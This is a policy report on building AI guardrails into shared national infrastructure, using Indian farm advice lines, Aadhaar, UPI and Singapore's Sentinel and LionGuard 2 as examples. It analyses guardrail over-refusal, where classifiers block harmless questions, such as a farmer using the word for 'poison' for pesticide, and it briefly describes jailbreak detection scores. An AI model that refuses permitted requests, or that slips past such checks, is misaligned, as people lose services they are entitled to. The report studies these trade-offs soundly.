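# Risks of building AI guardrails into shared national infrastructure

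## What shared infrastructure and AI guardrails are

An AI guardrail is a control that checks what people send to an AI system, what the system sends back, or what it is about to do, and can block, change or flag any of these. A ministry or company that offers a chatbot usually adds its own guardrail. Some governments and foundations now want to build guardrails once, inside digital systems that a whole country's services already share, so that a village cooperative gets the same protection as a large bank. Critics would rather let each service keep its own, and a middle camp prefers common standards that several operators can implement. The main dispute is over whether a faulty shared guardrail would take down every service, fail the same people in all of them, or deny someone a service they had a right to.

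### Digital public infrastructure

Governments call such shared systems digital public infrastructure, or DPI. *Decoding Digital Public Infrastructure* (Srinivasan, Sharma and Sarma, 2025) uses the definition from India's G20 task force, which describes DPI as secure, interoperable systems that give "equitable access to public and private services at societal scale". The paper compares DPI to a railway. The government lays the track, common software components act as the signalling, and public and private services are the trains.

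Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, is the best-known case. About 1.3 billion people hold an Aadhaar number, or 96.8 percent of the population by Srinivasan and colleagues' count. To verify a customer's identity, a bank sends her number and a fresh fingerprint, face image or one-time code to a central system run by a public body, the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), and the system returns a yes or no. Chawala and Iyer (2025), in *Foundations of Digital Public Infrastructure*, count 27.07 billion such checks in the financial year 2024-25, or about 74 million a day. By September 2026, more than 600 organisations were using Aadhaar, the system was handling about 100 million checks a day, and the UIDAI was preparing for 250 to 300 million, according to IANS's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026).

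The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) moves money between any two bank accounts within seconds, whichever app the payer and the payee use. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) operates it. IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026) reports 24.72 billion transactions in November 2026, about 824 million a day. Most of these payments are small. IANS's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026), using central bank data, reports that in the first half of 2026 UPI carried 86.7 percent of India's payment transactions by number but only 9.6 percent by value, with an average payment of 1,297 rupees. A UPI failure would disrupt small businesses such as tea stalls and pharmacies long before it affected large companies.

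Both systems are shared layers, components that many services call and none controls alone. Chawala and Iyer stress that users keep their freedom of choice, since anyone can link any bank account to any UPI app. That freedom does not extend to the layer itself. A customer who dislikes one payment app can switch to another, but both apps send the payment through the same NPCI system.

### What a guardrail checks

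GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, uses the word "guardrail" only for a component separate from the language model. One guardrail checks the user's prompt before it reaches the model, and another checks the answer before it reaches the user. Systems that can take actions, such as filing an application or sending a payment, also need a check on the action.

The simplest check is a rule, such as a list of forbidden words. A classifier is a model that scores text for harm, usually between 0 and 1, and the deployer (the body that offers the service to users) sets the scores that trigger each action. In GovTech's example, the application logs content that scores up to 0.33, warns the user up to 0.66 and blocks anything higher. A source check compares a draft answer with an authoritative document. An identity check establishes who is asking, and a spending limit caps what an automated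 system may pay without a person's approval. Classifiers differ from the other checks because there is often no record against which to verify their scores.

### A farmer asks about a dose

In February 2026 India's government launched Bharat-VISTAAR, a farm advice service in Hindi and English. NITI Aayog's *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* (2026) describes it as national digital public infrastructure. Farmers can dial 155261 from any phone, without an app or an internet connection, according to Free Press Journal's *Bharat VISTAAR Agriculture AI Tool Launched In India*. The CSR Journal quotes the agriculture minister listing pesticides among the things they can ask about. The state of Maharashtra's version, MahaVISTAAR, had answered over 1.5 million questions and had more than 400,000 active users when its project director described it for the IndiaAI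 Mission's 2026 casebook.

A potato grower with blight in the field might call such a line and ask how much fungicide to mix into a tank. *KrishokTech* (Reza, Maria and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bengali research system that runs its checks in a fixed order, which this example call can follow.

Software turns the speech into text and maps dialect words and unusual spellings onto standard ones. A rule then picks out requests that the system's policy never allows the model to answer. The system refers questions about applying paraquat, a highly toxic weedkiller, to a call centre, and questions about poisoning to the emergency number. A rule that covered only formal English and Bengali script caught 1 of 85 risky requests in colloquial, indirect or Latin-script wording. With the mapping, it caught all 85 and flagged none of 15 harmless questions.

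The system next identifies the crop, asking the grower if they have not named one, because a dose for potatoes may be wrong for chillies. It then retrieves official guidance on that crop only. Without this restriction, 146 of 400 test searches returned at least one passage about another crop. A language model then drafts an answer. A source check compares every dose in the draft with the retrieved passage and with the range that Bangladesh's agricultural institutes permit, and deletes any sentence that fails. The system checks doses because a wrong one can lose farmers money or harm their health. For the same reason, *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) rates general-purpose models as a poor fit for farm advice. Reza and colleagues tested the check by planting 118 wrong doses in answers they had already verified. It caught 114 of them and rejected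 none of the 38 clean answers. These are laboratory results for one component, based on errors the researchers introduced themselves, and nobody has yet measured what farmers do with the advice.

*Pezego-HITL* (2026) describes a design for Ghana in which software checks draft advice against registered pesticide ingredients and the crop's growth stage. A local agricultural extension officer then verifies the advice before the farmer receives it.

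If the grower now asks the line to file a subsidy claim, the service must act on the grower's behalf as well as give advice. An Aadhaar check would confirm who is claiming. If the service could also order the fungicide, a spending limit of, say, 2,000 rupees would keep a misheard quantity from emptying the grower's account.

### Who controls the guardrail

A guardrail for this call could sit in the model, the application or the shared layer, and its location largely determines who controls it.

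The company that builds a model decides which guardrails go inside it. Most commercial models are trained to refuse some requests, and model companies also offer separate moderation tools. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* says OpenAI's tool sorts text into OpenAI's own policy categories and leaves the developer to filter, block or review it. Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* describes a similar classifier, as well as an option for customers to set moderation rules in each request. These tools give the deployer some control, but it has none over what the company changes inside the model, which is one reason GovTech gives for keeping a separate guardrail.

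The deployer sets the guardrails within the application. An agriculture department, for example, would choose its own forbidden topics, dose tables and thresholds. GovTech recommends adjusting these to the setting, so a health service might accept more false alarms than a customer service desk in order to catch more harm. The IndiaAI Mission's casebook lists answers tied to named sources, language checks and confidence thresholds among MahaVISTAAR's safeguards, and it includes the agriculture department and the state's agricultural universities among the final authorities on content.

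In the shared layer, the decision passes to an operator, which runs the layer day to day. A diagram by Babu in *OpenAgriNet*, a slide deck from the Indian non-profit EkStep Foundation, shows four services drawing on the same institutional data: Bharat-VISTAAR, MahaVISTAAR, the dairy cooperative Amul's assistant and the state of Bihar's farm service. A guardrail placed where they connect to that data could check the traffic of all four, and none of them could change it alone. Projects in India and Singapore already show signs of moving toward this arrangement.

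One body can control a check without running it centrally, though. In September 2026 the UIDAI, which writes the Aadhaar face check, released software that lets banks run copies of it on their own servers, as Free Press Journal's *UIDAI Launches New Aadhaar Face Authentication SDK* (2026) reports.

### Ways to fail

The farmer's call can go wrong in several ways, and the arguments over shared guardrails depend on keeping them apart.

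| Term | Meaning | In the farmer's case |
|---|---|---|
| False refusal | A guardrail or check blocks a request that it should allow | The grower says "poison" for pesticide and gets a safety warning in place of a dose |
| Missed harm | A guardrail or check allows something that it should block | A dose ten times too strong reaches the grower |
| Exclusion error | A person with a right to a benefit or service does not get it | The grower qualifies for a subsidy, but the fingerprint check fails and the claim stops |
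| Single point of failure | A component whose failure stops everything that depends on it | The shared guardrail goes down, and the farm, health and banking lines go silent together |
| Failing closed | When the control is down, every request stops | No caller gets an answer until the guardrail is back |
| Failing open | When the control is down, every request goes through unchecked | Callers get doses that nothing has checked |
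| Monoculture | Many decision-makers rely on the same system or on systems with shared parts | The state line, the dairy assistant and the bank's chatbot all use one classifier |
| Correlated failure | Several systems fail on the same cases more often than chance would produce | A dialect phrase that trips one assistant trips the others too |
| Fallback | Another way to get the service when the main check fails or is unavailable | An agronomist at a call centre answers |

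Whether a control should fail closed (blocking answers when it breaks) or fail open (letting them through unchecked) depends on the request. An hour without an answer about a fungicide dose does little damage compared with a wrong dose, but a farmer who gets no warning of an approaching hailstorm for an hour may lose the crop. A shared guardrail that handles both kinds of request needs a separate setting for each.

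### Moving the threshold

Reducing false refusals tends to increase missed harms, and vice versa. For example, a classifier might score ten calls to the line. The six harmless calls score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.72, and the four harmful ones score 0.40, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95.

| Block at or above | False refusals (of 6) | Missed harms (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
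| 0.75 | 0 | 2 |

No threshold brings both columns to zero, because one harmless call scores 0.72 and one harmful call only 0.40. The harmful call might be a calm, polite question about spraying a banned product the day before market. The harmless one might be a grower asking which poison to put on spotted leaves. A sample question in Reza and colleagues' demonstration uses *bish*, which means "poison", for pesticide. English words can mislead a classifier in the same way. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example of a pupil who asks how not to "bomb" a test. A better classifier would separate the two groups of scores further and improve both columns, while moving the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

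Current products handle this trade-off very differently. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guardrail models and finds that some, including Google's ShieldGemma series, block large amounts of safe content, while others let through much unsafe content. Only a few come near a balance, so choosing a product also means choosing which error to prefer.

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compares classifiers after setting each one's threshold so that it flags at most 5 percent of safe items. At that setting, the paper's own classifier catches 78.6 percent of harmful requests, and the next best catches 66.1 percent. Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that one in a thousand of MahaVISTAAR's 1.5 million questions is harmful. At those rates, the paper's classifier would catch 1,179 harmful questions, miss 321, and flag about 75,000 harmless ones, or about 64 for every harmful question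 it caught. Ovalle and colleagues built it to sort logged English conversations for human reviewers, where a false flag takes a little of a reviewer's time. On a live phone line that blocked every flagged question, the same setting would leave about 75,000 harmless questions from farmers unanswered. Real traffic will not match a benchmark exactly, but a rate near 5 percent is plausible. The variants of another recent guardrail, *PGuard* (2026), blocked on average between 3.69 and 5.05 percent of harmless text queries from real use.

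### Identity and payments as evidence

National AI guardrails are too new to have a long record of failure. Aadhaar and UPI have one, from Aadhaar's failures at ration shops and UPI's outages. They also share the feature in dispute, which is that a single automated system stands between large numbers of people and services. The comparison works best for breakdowns, because an unresponsive server halts a payment and a content check in much the same way.

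The comparison with fingerprint checks is weaker for errors of judgement. An investigator can establish that a fingerprint machine was wrong, because the print either belongs to the person at the counter or does not. Often no such fact can settle whether a judgement about content was wrong. Ovalle and colleagues used a panel of language models to label training data, and the panel matched the majority of three human annotators on 88 percent of requests and 83 percent of responses. They also removed about 16 percent of the items in publicly available safety benchmarks, because two AI judges both classed the original labels as conflicting with the team's own policy. The original labellers were following a different policy, so it is hard to say that either side was mistaken. A content guardrail's error rate mostly measures how often it departs from a particular policy, and a shared guardrail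 would make one body's policy the standard for every service.

The farmer's call raises both sorts of question. The question about the dose has a right answer, or at least an official range. Refusing to discuss paraquat at all is a policy choice, and another ministry could reasonably choose to explain safe handling. Fraud controls on payments fall somewhere between the two. They score behaviour much as a classifier scores text, but a payment eventually turns out to be fraudulent or not.

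The potential harm also differs. A family wrongly turned away by a ration shop loses food it is legally entitled to. A farmer whose question is wrongly refused loses some help but can rephrase the question or call someone else, while a person with a worn fingerprint can't change it. Exclusion figures from Aadhaar therefore probably overstate the harm of a wrong refusal for ordinary chatbot advice. The difference shrinks when AI services handle official business. Babu's plans connect the farm assistant to scheme applications and grievance systems, where a guardrail that wrongly blocks a request can keep a person from a benefit, just as a failed fingerprint scan can.

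## The case for building guardrails once in the shared layer

Supporters of shared guardrails want a public body to build them once, so that each deployer doesn't have to build its own. A farm cooperative that opens an advice line needs someone to list the local words for pesticide, keep the subsidy rules current and test the line against hostile callers. A large bank can pay for that work, but a cooperative usually cannot. India has produced the most ambitious plans for shared guardrails, and Singapore's government already runs a smaller version for its own agencies.

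### Writing the law into the system

In November 2025 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, written by a committee it had appointed that July. The committee sees no need for a separate AI law at this stage. It favours a techno-legal approach, which builds legal requirements into the design of technical systems so that "digital architecture enforces what law requires". Under an ordinary data protection law, a regulator can punish a company after it shares a customer's records without consent. A techno-legal system would not release the records until it had the customer's consent.

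The committee takes India's existing DPI as its model. It argues that systems like Aadhaar and UPI can reach very large numbers of people with privacy and auditability built in, and that automated, standardised checks reduce administrative work. It also argues that deploying AI across a country can be too expensive for poorer states, and that developers have less to build when they can reuse an identity database, a data exchange and a payment system.

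All of this favours putting controls into shared systems, but the committee does not propose one national guardrail for AI content. The guardrails it discusses belong to developers and deployers, and it wants computing power made available for testing them. Enforcement stays with sector regulators such as the central bank. The committee recommends techno-legal measures to "buttress" existing laws and voluntary commitments when the regulatory goal is clear and many people would benefit. It adds that these measures tend to work best when they have been tested beforehand.

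Its main worked example is DEPA for AI Training, which applies India's Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), a system for sharing personal data with permission. DEPA began in finance, where a consent token, a digital record of what a person has agreed to share, governs each transfer. In AI training, the same mechanism would control which personal data a developer could use and would create a record for auditors.

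The committee names two drawbacks. Privacy-enhancing technologies can lower a model's performance on some benchmarks, and the architecture can do little about a model's effects after training. The second drawback matters more for a guardrail, since a model trained only on data used with proper consent can still tell a farmer to use ten times the right dose. The committee looks to bias audits, transparency rules and sector regulation to deal with such harms. DEPA is therefore good evidence that India can enforce a consent rule through shared infrastructure, but, like Aadhaar's fingerprint checks, it is weak evidence about guardrails that judge content.

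The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, the government's chief science adviser, took the idea further in a white paper released on 23 January 2026 (IANS, *Centre releases white paper on strengthening AI governance*). The office considers traditional "command-and-control" laws insufficient for AI systems, which adapt, scale and cross borders, according to a summary by the Independent Directors Databank (2026). It wants technical controls inside AI systems at every stage of their life, anchored in existing laws (Bansal, 2026, *Why India's Latest AI Governance White Paper Rejects a Standalone AI Law*).

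Those controls include "AI firewalls", according to *Summary of Office of PSA's Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance* (2026), by the Indian data security body DSCI. The term is usually another name for guardrails. The summary also describes a plan to automate compliance through DPI. *Top 14 Insights from “Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance”*, by the law firm AMLEGALS, lists low-cost compliance through public infrastructure as one of the framework's four pillars. This is the closest the Indian government comes to making the case for a shared guardrail. A start-up could meet some of its legal duties by connecting to a public system instead of hiring people to build its own.

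Vision IAS's *White Paper on 'Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework'* (2026), a study note for civil service candidates, lists several difficulties with the plan: balancing privacy against performance, keeping systems accurate while adding compliance measures, aligning with other countries' rules, and distinguishing an AI system's users from its subjects. A farmer who phones an advice line is a user, but one whose subsidy claim an official runs through an AI tool is a subject, and a firewall that screens prompts would receive none from him.

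### EkStep's shared protocol

The EkStep Foundation, whose plans for farm services include Bharat-VISTAAR and its state counterparts, has published a more specific design in *The Guardrails of Progress* (2026). Its People+ai initiative wrote the paper with Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. EkStep argues that safety should be "designed like road guardrails, rather than left to individual drivers to figure out", and intends to treat it as "a shared public protocol".

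People+ai sets out four contextual tests that AI benchmarks written for English-speaking users tend to miss. They are easiest to follow with the potato grower on the line:

- **Groundedness.** Every answer must rest on a verified source, such as a government gazette or university research. The fungicide dose has to come from one.
- **Stability under challenge.** If the grower objects that a neighbour uses double the dose, the assistant should not change a correct answer to please them.
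- **Temporal awareness.** The assistant must separate this year's subsidy from one that has expired.
- **Jurisdiction sensitivity.** It must know which rules come from the central government and which apply only in Maharashtra.

Three of these tests depend on good records of which guidance is official, which schemes have lapsed and where each one applies. One body could keep those records for every farm line in the country. If twenty lines each kept their own, they would repeat the work and eventually give different answers about the same subsidy. People+ai does not make this argument explicitly, but it is probably the best reason to share this kind of check.

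Two projects are testing the design. In the first, the partners are testing Claude on local accents and regional dialects inside OpenAgriNet, EkStep's farm services network. They want the assistant to give crop advice without offering legal or political opinions, and never to promote a particular brand. The second, a prototype for small businesses, gathers scattered public information about export incentives and government schemes and supplies it to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to data. If a turnover threshold looks out of date, the agent should flag it rather than guess. People+ai reports no results from either project.

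The design also leaves open where the protection would sit. People+ai centres the design on Claude's constitution, a set of written principles that Anthropic trains the model to follow. Anthropic controls the constitution, and a farm service that switched to another company's model would lose it. The service could still use the four tests, since anyone can apply them to any model. In that respect, the "protocol" is more like a common standard than a single filter for all traffic.

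EkStep has much more experience of sharing the voice technology itself. The EkStep Foundation reports that in January and February 2026, twenty organisations, including state governments and central ministries, used AI voice agents on its programme for 7.4 million minutes. The agents reached about 5 million people, for roughly a minute and a half each. EkStep credits Anthropic with "collaboration on Trust, Safety & Moderation layer", but doesn't describe how that layer is designed, who operates it or how often it makes errors. The calls show that ministries and charities will share a voice platform, but we can't yet judge from them how well a shared safety check works on it.

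EkStep also funded a study of the risks such a layer would face. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026) begins a database of AI risks specific to India, starting with education and lending. It counts a harm as an AI safety risk if deploying a new version of the AI could conceivably remove it. This definition covers caste bias and the exclusion of people who speak a regional dialect, but not breakdowns caused by the destruction of physical infrastructure, because a better model would not have prevented them. That is a sensible boundary for a study of model design, but it means the database omits some of the outages that worry critics of shared systems.

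In ASTRA, Aggarwal and colleagues judge India's record of documented AI harms "currently insufficient" and argue that researchers can often classify a harm without being able to estimate its probability. The guidelines committee reached a similar view and proposed a national incident database. Two of ASTRA's other observations raise doubts about a national guardrail on a foreign company's model. It says that measures such as guardrails and audits are not universal, and that heavy reliance on foreign interfaces for critical identity or payment systems makes those systems fragile.

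### Singapore's Sentinel

Singapore's GovTech has a shared guardrail, Sentinel, that agencies can use. GovTech describes it as "Guardrails as a Service" (*Sentinel*). An agency's application sends text to Sentinel, specifies which checks to run and receives a score from each.

A sample response in GovTech Singapore's quick-start guide shows why an application might want several guardrails. A check for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules, returned a score of 0.98, and a check for off-topic requests returned 0.29. LionGuard, which checks for harmful language, found none in any of its categories. The message was almost certainly an attack, but it was evidently polite, so a filter for offensive words alone would have let it through. GovTech also planned checks for personal data and for leaks of an application's hidden instructions.

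GovTech Singapore's playbook for government developers adds that Sentinel works with any language model and has adjustable thresholds. GovTech's *Features & Roadmap* describes a single service for many agencies, with a library of guardrails from GovTech and other developers. GovTech thus shares the detectors and leaves deployers some control over how to act on the scores.

PlatformAI, GovTech's one-stop service for building AI applications, is the clearest working example of guardrails built into a shared layer. According to Thian's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*, it gives agencies access to approved commercial models with Sentinel's guardrails already built in, so agencies don't have to find, choose or install their own. Thian doesn't say whether an agency can adjust the built-in guardrails or turn them off, so it is unclear how much control the agency gives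 up.

Official descriptions of Sentinel's status are inconsistent. The product page, last updated on 22 May 2025, labels it a proof of concept. The quick-start guide describes it as a closed beta, unsuitable for production systems, and says a production-grade service was planned for 2025. By November 2025, GovTech Singapore's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025) told agencies to apply Sentinel before going live. In April 2026, GovTech Singapore's *Governing AI Responsibly* (2026) presented it as one of the two main parts of the government's AI safety toolkit. Thian's report comes from a keynote that GovTech's chief executive, Goh Wei Boon, gave on 17 April, apparently also in 2026.

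The later accounts deserve more weight, so Sentinel is most likely a live service today and the older labels are out of date. GovTech Singapore is still expanding the system around it. In July 2026 it held a developer session, *Delivering AI as a Capability* (2026), to introduce PlatformAI and its guardrails. It also advertised this year for a product manager to build the platform's "Safety Stack" of guardrails and automated tests.

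None of these accounts gives the number of agencies that use Sentinel, its downtime or the share of legitimate requests it blocks. Sentinel serves only the government, which has more than 2,000 digital systems, according to Goh. Indian DPI also serves banks, shops and charities, which answer to different regulators and cannot all take instructions from one technology agency.

### Inside LionGuard 2

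The best-documented part of Sentinel is its detector for harmful language. Tan, Chua and colleagues (*LionGuard 2*, 2025) built it for Singapore, where people mix English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil, often in one sentence. This mixture is called Singlish.

LionGuard 2 first uses an OpenAI model to convert text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents the text's meaning. A small 3.2-megabyte classifier then turns the embedding into scores for hate, sexual content, self-harm, insults, violence and misconduct, and an overall score for unsafe content. Four of the six categories have two levels of severity, and the score for the severe level can never exceed the score for the mild one. For example, text can't score higher for hate speech than for discriminatory content, because hate speech is by definition also discriminatory.

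GovTech trained only the classifier. The training set held 26,207 texts: 20,333 comments from Singaporean online forums, 2,098 comments that a language model had rewritten as chatbot requests, and 3,776 texts from public English datasets. Three language models labelled the texts. The team chose them from six candidates because their judgements were closest to those of six human annotators. It discarded texts on which the models disagreed, which makes the labels cleaner but probably leaves the classifier fewer borderline cases to learn from.

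Tan and colleagues measured it on 17 benchmarks: one internal test, twelve sets in Singapore's languages and four in general English. They report the F1 score, which falls with both kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × harms caught ÷ (2 × harms caught + false refusals + missed harms)

Suppose a test contains 100 harmful texts. A guardrail that catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 20 harmless ones scores 160 ÷ 200, or 80 percent. One that catches 67 and flags nothing harmless also scores 80 percent. An F1 score therefore can't tell an agency which error its users will meet more often. With that in mind, these are the F1 scores, in percent, on RabakBench, a Singaporean benchmark that covers all four languages:

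| Language | LionGuard 2 | Best of six other systems | OpenAI's moderation tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singlish | 88.1 | 69.6 (Amazon) | 64.0 |
| Chinese | 87.8 | 74.0 (Google) | 66.1 |
| Malay | 78.4 | 69.7 (OpenAI) | 69.7 |
| Tamil | 66.6 | 73.4 (Google) | 7.4 |

Tan and colleagues' two tables give the Chinese and Malay scores in opposite orders. This report uses the order that matches the figures Gabriel Chua, one of the developers, gave to Thian in *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs*. LionGuard 2 leads in both languages either way. It trails in Tamil on all three local benchmarks, including one where Meta's LlamaGuard 3 scores 87.6 to its 71.5.

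The lead should be discounted somewhat, because members of the same team created RabakBench and translated every rival's categories into GovTech's own before scoring. They also applied a threshold of 0.5 to every system, though a deployer would normally tune it. Part of the lead therefore reflects fit with GovTech's policy, and a hospital with a different policy should expect a smaller benefit.

LionGuard 2's results on the four general English sets are mixed. It ranks first on two, but both contain only unsafe prompts, so they don't test whether a guardrail wrongly refuses safe ones. Amazon's product beats it on one of the other two sets, and all six rivals beat it on the other.

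LionGuard 2 also depends heavily on OpenAI's embeddings. When the team replaced them with the best of five alternatives, the Singlish score fell from 88.1 to 64.2. If OpenAI updates its embedding model, GovTech may have to retrain and retest the detector. GovTech has since reduced this dependence. GovTech Singapore's *LionGuard* lists version 2.1, which uses Google's embeddings, and a "lite" version with an open model that deployers can run themselves.

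### How strong the arguments are

The need for pooled local data has the best evidence behind it. Tan and colleagues trained the same classifier on different datasets. It averaged 80.3 percent when trained on Singaporean comments alone and 45.3 percent when trained on public English data alone. Combining the two raised the average only to 81.5 percent.

A guardrail trained only on Singlish scored 50.9 on RabakBench's Tamil texts, and adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil examples cut its score to 23.1. The team suspects that the translating model lost the toxicity or misread the context. A clinic or cooperative that wants a decent guardrail in a smaller language therefore needs thousands of genuine local examples, and very few will have them.

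This supports pooling the data, which is different from sending everyone's traffic through one service. GovTech publishes LionGuard 2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained classifier, so others can download it and run their own copy. It keeps the full training set private because of user privacy and copyright, which are fair reasons for one trusted body to collect the examples but not for that body to check every message.

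It is plausible that building guardrails once would also save money and expertise, but the evidence for this is thinner. India's guidelines committee says that public officials often lack the technical knowledge to evaluate AI purchases or manage their risks, but it offers no measurements. GovTech Singapore's *Machine Learning & AI Enterprise-level Secure Tool-Suite for Reliable Operations (MAESTRO)* claims that a shared platform for building AI models, with users in 40 agencies, saves each agency 2 million Singapore dollars. This is GovTech's own estimate for a whole development platform, and a guardrail would presumably save much less.

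LionGuard 2 suggests that most of the effort in building a guardrail lies outside training. In a pilot, the team trained a classifier of this type in about a minute on an ordinary processor, and it performed about as well as a version of LlamaGuard 3 that took 16 hours to adapt on a specialised chip. A small deployer could not easily repeat the rest of the work, which included defining the harms, collecting the comments, checking the labels against human judgement and having native speakers attack the finished classifier with 391 test cases. Sharing that classifier saves nearly all of this work, whoever runs it.

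A stronger argument for a shared running service is that one fix reaches everyone who uses it. When LionGuard 2 replaced its predecessor on the government's platform, the Singlish score on RabakBench rose from 58.4 to 88.1. Agencies that call the detector through Sentinel did not have to build the improvement themselves. A deployer with its own copy has to notice the new version, test it and install it, and many would be slow to do so.

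The same upgrade lowered the Tamil score on RabakBench from 69.1 to 66.6, although Tamil scores rose steeply on the two other local benchmarks. In a shared service, setbacks reach every agency as quickly as fixes do. Whether agencies gain overall depends on how carefully the operator tests each release in every language. The published evidence covers benchmarks and does not compare live traffic before and after the change.

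Supporters also expect a single system to be easier to audit. Someone who wants to know how government chatbots treat Malay speakers could test one detector instead of fifty. Singapore already automates some audits of this kind. Its rules for government IT systems, known as IM8, are machine-readable, and Thian reports that system owners can check their code against them daily. Even with IM8, GovTech has moved away from what Goh called a "one-size-fits-all approach" and now matches the controls to each system's risk.

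Easier auditing of AI guardrails is still mostly a plan. GovTech's job advertisement describes dashboards that the new manager would design to give a unified view of AI compliance across the government. Outsiders can test LionGuard 2 because its weights are public, but an auditor would still have to visit each agency to find out which scores it uses and where it has set its thresholds. The choice of scores matters because LionGuard 2's overall verdict contradicts its category scores on about 4 percent of examples, so two agencies could send it the same sentence, rely on different scores and treat the user differently.

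## The case for leaving guardrails to each service

The first argument for letting each deployer choose and run its own guardrail is that the rule can fit the service. A clinic's assistant should fully answer a question about how much paracetamol is dangerous, while a school's maths tutor need only send the pupil to an adult. Such differences between agencies make an auditor's job harder, but they can be deliberate. There are four other arguments: a failure stays local, users can go elsewhere, no single body decides what every public AI service may say, and it is clear who is responsible for a mistake.

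Much of the case for leaving guardrails to each service comes from an older dispute over whether social media companies should share lists of banned material, and from research on fairness in automated hiring. Neither was about national AI guardrails, and some of the ideas apply to them better than others.

### Keeping mistakes local

Internet companies have shared lists of banned images for well over a decade. In 2009 Microsoft and the researcher Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which converts an image into a hash, a string of numbers that acts as its fingerprint. Non-profits such as Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) keep databases of hashes of known child abuse images. A platform compares each new upload with the database and can block a match before anyone sees it.

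In *The Rise of Content Cartels*, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2020) describes how a shared list can go wrong. In 2008 the IWF mistakenly listed the cover of an album by the rock band Scorpions. Internet providers blocked the band's Wikipedia page, and most British users could no longer edit Wikipedia. If each provider had kept its own list, one provider's mistake would have affected only its own customers. Douek adds that once a platform misclassifies an image as terrorist material and shares the result, the image is much more likely to disappear from every participating platform.

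A shared body can, however, run checks that a single service cannot. According to the IWF's *All-time hash data*, human assessors now grade every abuse image its analysts find, and a separate team reviews their work. The IWF's *Annual Report 2025* counts 317,101 images and videos added to the list that year, or about 870 a day. A small forum could not review its uploads that carefully. So although a mistake in a shared list spreads further, the list may well contain fewer mistakes.

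A faulty classifier is harder to correct than a faulty list. The IWF could fix its error by deleting an entry, but a classifier that scores the word *bish* as a threat will misjudge future sentences too, and its operator may have to retrain it. The case for confining failures to one service is therefore somewhat stronger for AI guardrails than for lists of known images.

### Rules that fit the service

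Brian Fishman, Facebook's head of counterterrorism when Douek wrote, pointed out that academics, journalists and anti-extremism activists may all have good reasons to share terrorist propaganda. A news archive and a children's game could reasonably treat the same video differently. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) similarly argues that employers value different things in an applicant, and that a standardised algorithm will miss some of them.

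One answer is to share the detector and let each service adjust it. Singapore's Sentinel works roughly this way, and Douek praises the internet company Cloudflare for letting clients calibrate its tool for detecting child abuse images.

Adjusting the threshold of a shared classifier does not always help. Suppose the classifier gives each request a single score for dangerous drug use. A nurse's request for the maximum dose for a small child scores 0.70, and a request from someone planning an overdose scores 0.65. A school can block both at 0.50 and lose little. A clinic that raises its threshold far enough to answer the nurse will also answer the person planning an overdose. The clinic needs a rule that distinguishes the two requests, and probably a crisis line for the person at risk. A looser version of the school's rule can't provide either. A shared guardrail could include a clinical rule,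 but someone who understands clinics would have to write it.

### A gate that everyone must pass

The argument that users need alternatives draws on a theory that Jain and colleagues take from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin. He studies bottlenecks, the narrow points people must pass through to reach a job, a home or an education.

Fishkin discusses an imaginary society where the only good job is being a warrior. At sixteen everyone enters the same contest of strength, courage and tactics, and the winners get the best food, housing and pay. Warriors' children have an unfair advantage because their parents train them. Suppose the society made the contest fair by sending every child to a warrior academy from birth. A child with a gift for writing or carpentry would still have no way to succeed, and someone who could be a good warrior but whose strengths the contest didn't measure would have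 no other contest to enter.

Fishkin assesses a bottleneck by its legitimacy and its severity. Legitimacy is how well someone can justify it. Severity depends on the range of people and opportunities it affects (pervasiveness) and on whether failing it excludes someone completely or only puts them at a disadvantage (strictness). He argues that a legitimate but severe bottleneck deserves more scrutiny than an illegitimate but mild one. Any test has flaws, and they do more damage when nobody can avoid the test.

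Take a grower whose word for pesticide trips a guardrail. In Fishkin's terms, the possibilities look roughly like this:

| Where the guardrail sits | Pervasiveness | Strictness |
|---|---|---|
| One dairy cooperative's advice line | Low | Low: the grower can call another line |
| Every public advice line | High | Moderate: the grower can still ask a neighbour or an agronomist |
| One department's subsidy claims | Low | High: no other department pays that subsidy |
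| Every public benefit claim | High | High |

A shared guardrail applies in more places, and for advice it is also stricter, because someone refused by one line now gets the same refusal from the others. Reviewing Douek's essay for Jotwell, James Grimmelmann calls the option of going elsewhere a classic safety valve when private platforms restrict speech. That option is a good argument for separate guardrails on advice but a weak one for entitlements such as the subsidy, because the grower can claim only from the department, even if it runs its own guardrail.

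Jain and colleagues also warn against simply counting operators. They imagine a society with a single algorithm that rewards 99 percent of people and excludes a different 1 percent each year. Nearly everyone there still has opportunities, even with only one algorithm. Conversely, people have no real choice when many organisations use the same algorithm. Few organisations can build their own, and Jain and colleagues report that over 60 percent of Fortune 100 companies use the same service to screen job applications. Deployers could likewise converge on one guardrail product, even if each is free to choose its own.

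When only one algorithm is available, Jain and colleagues support adding some randomness to uncertain decisions so that the same people do not lose every time. This suits allocating scarce places better than guardrails, because an attacker could resend a blocked request until it got through.

### Content cartels

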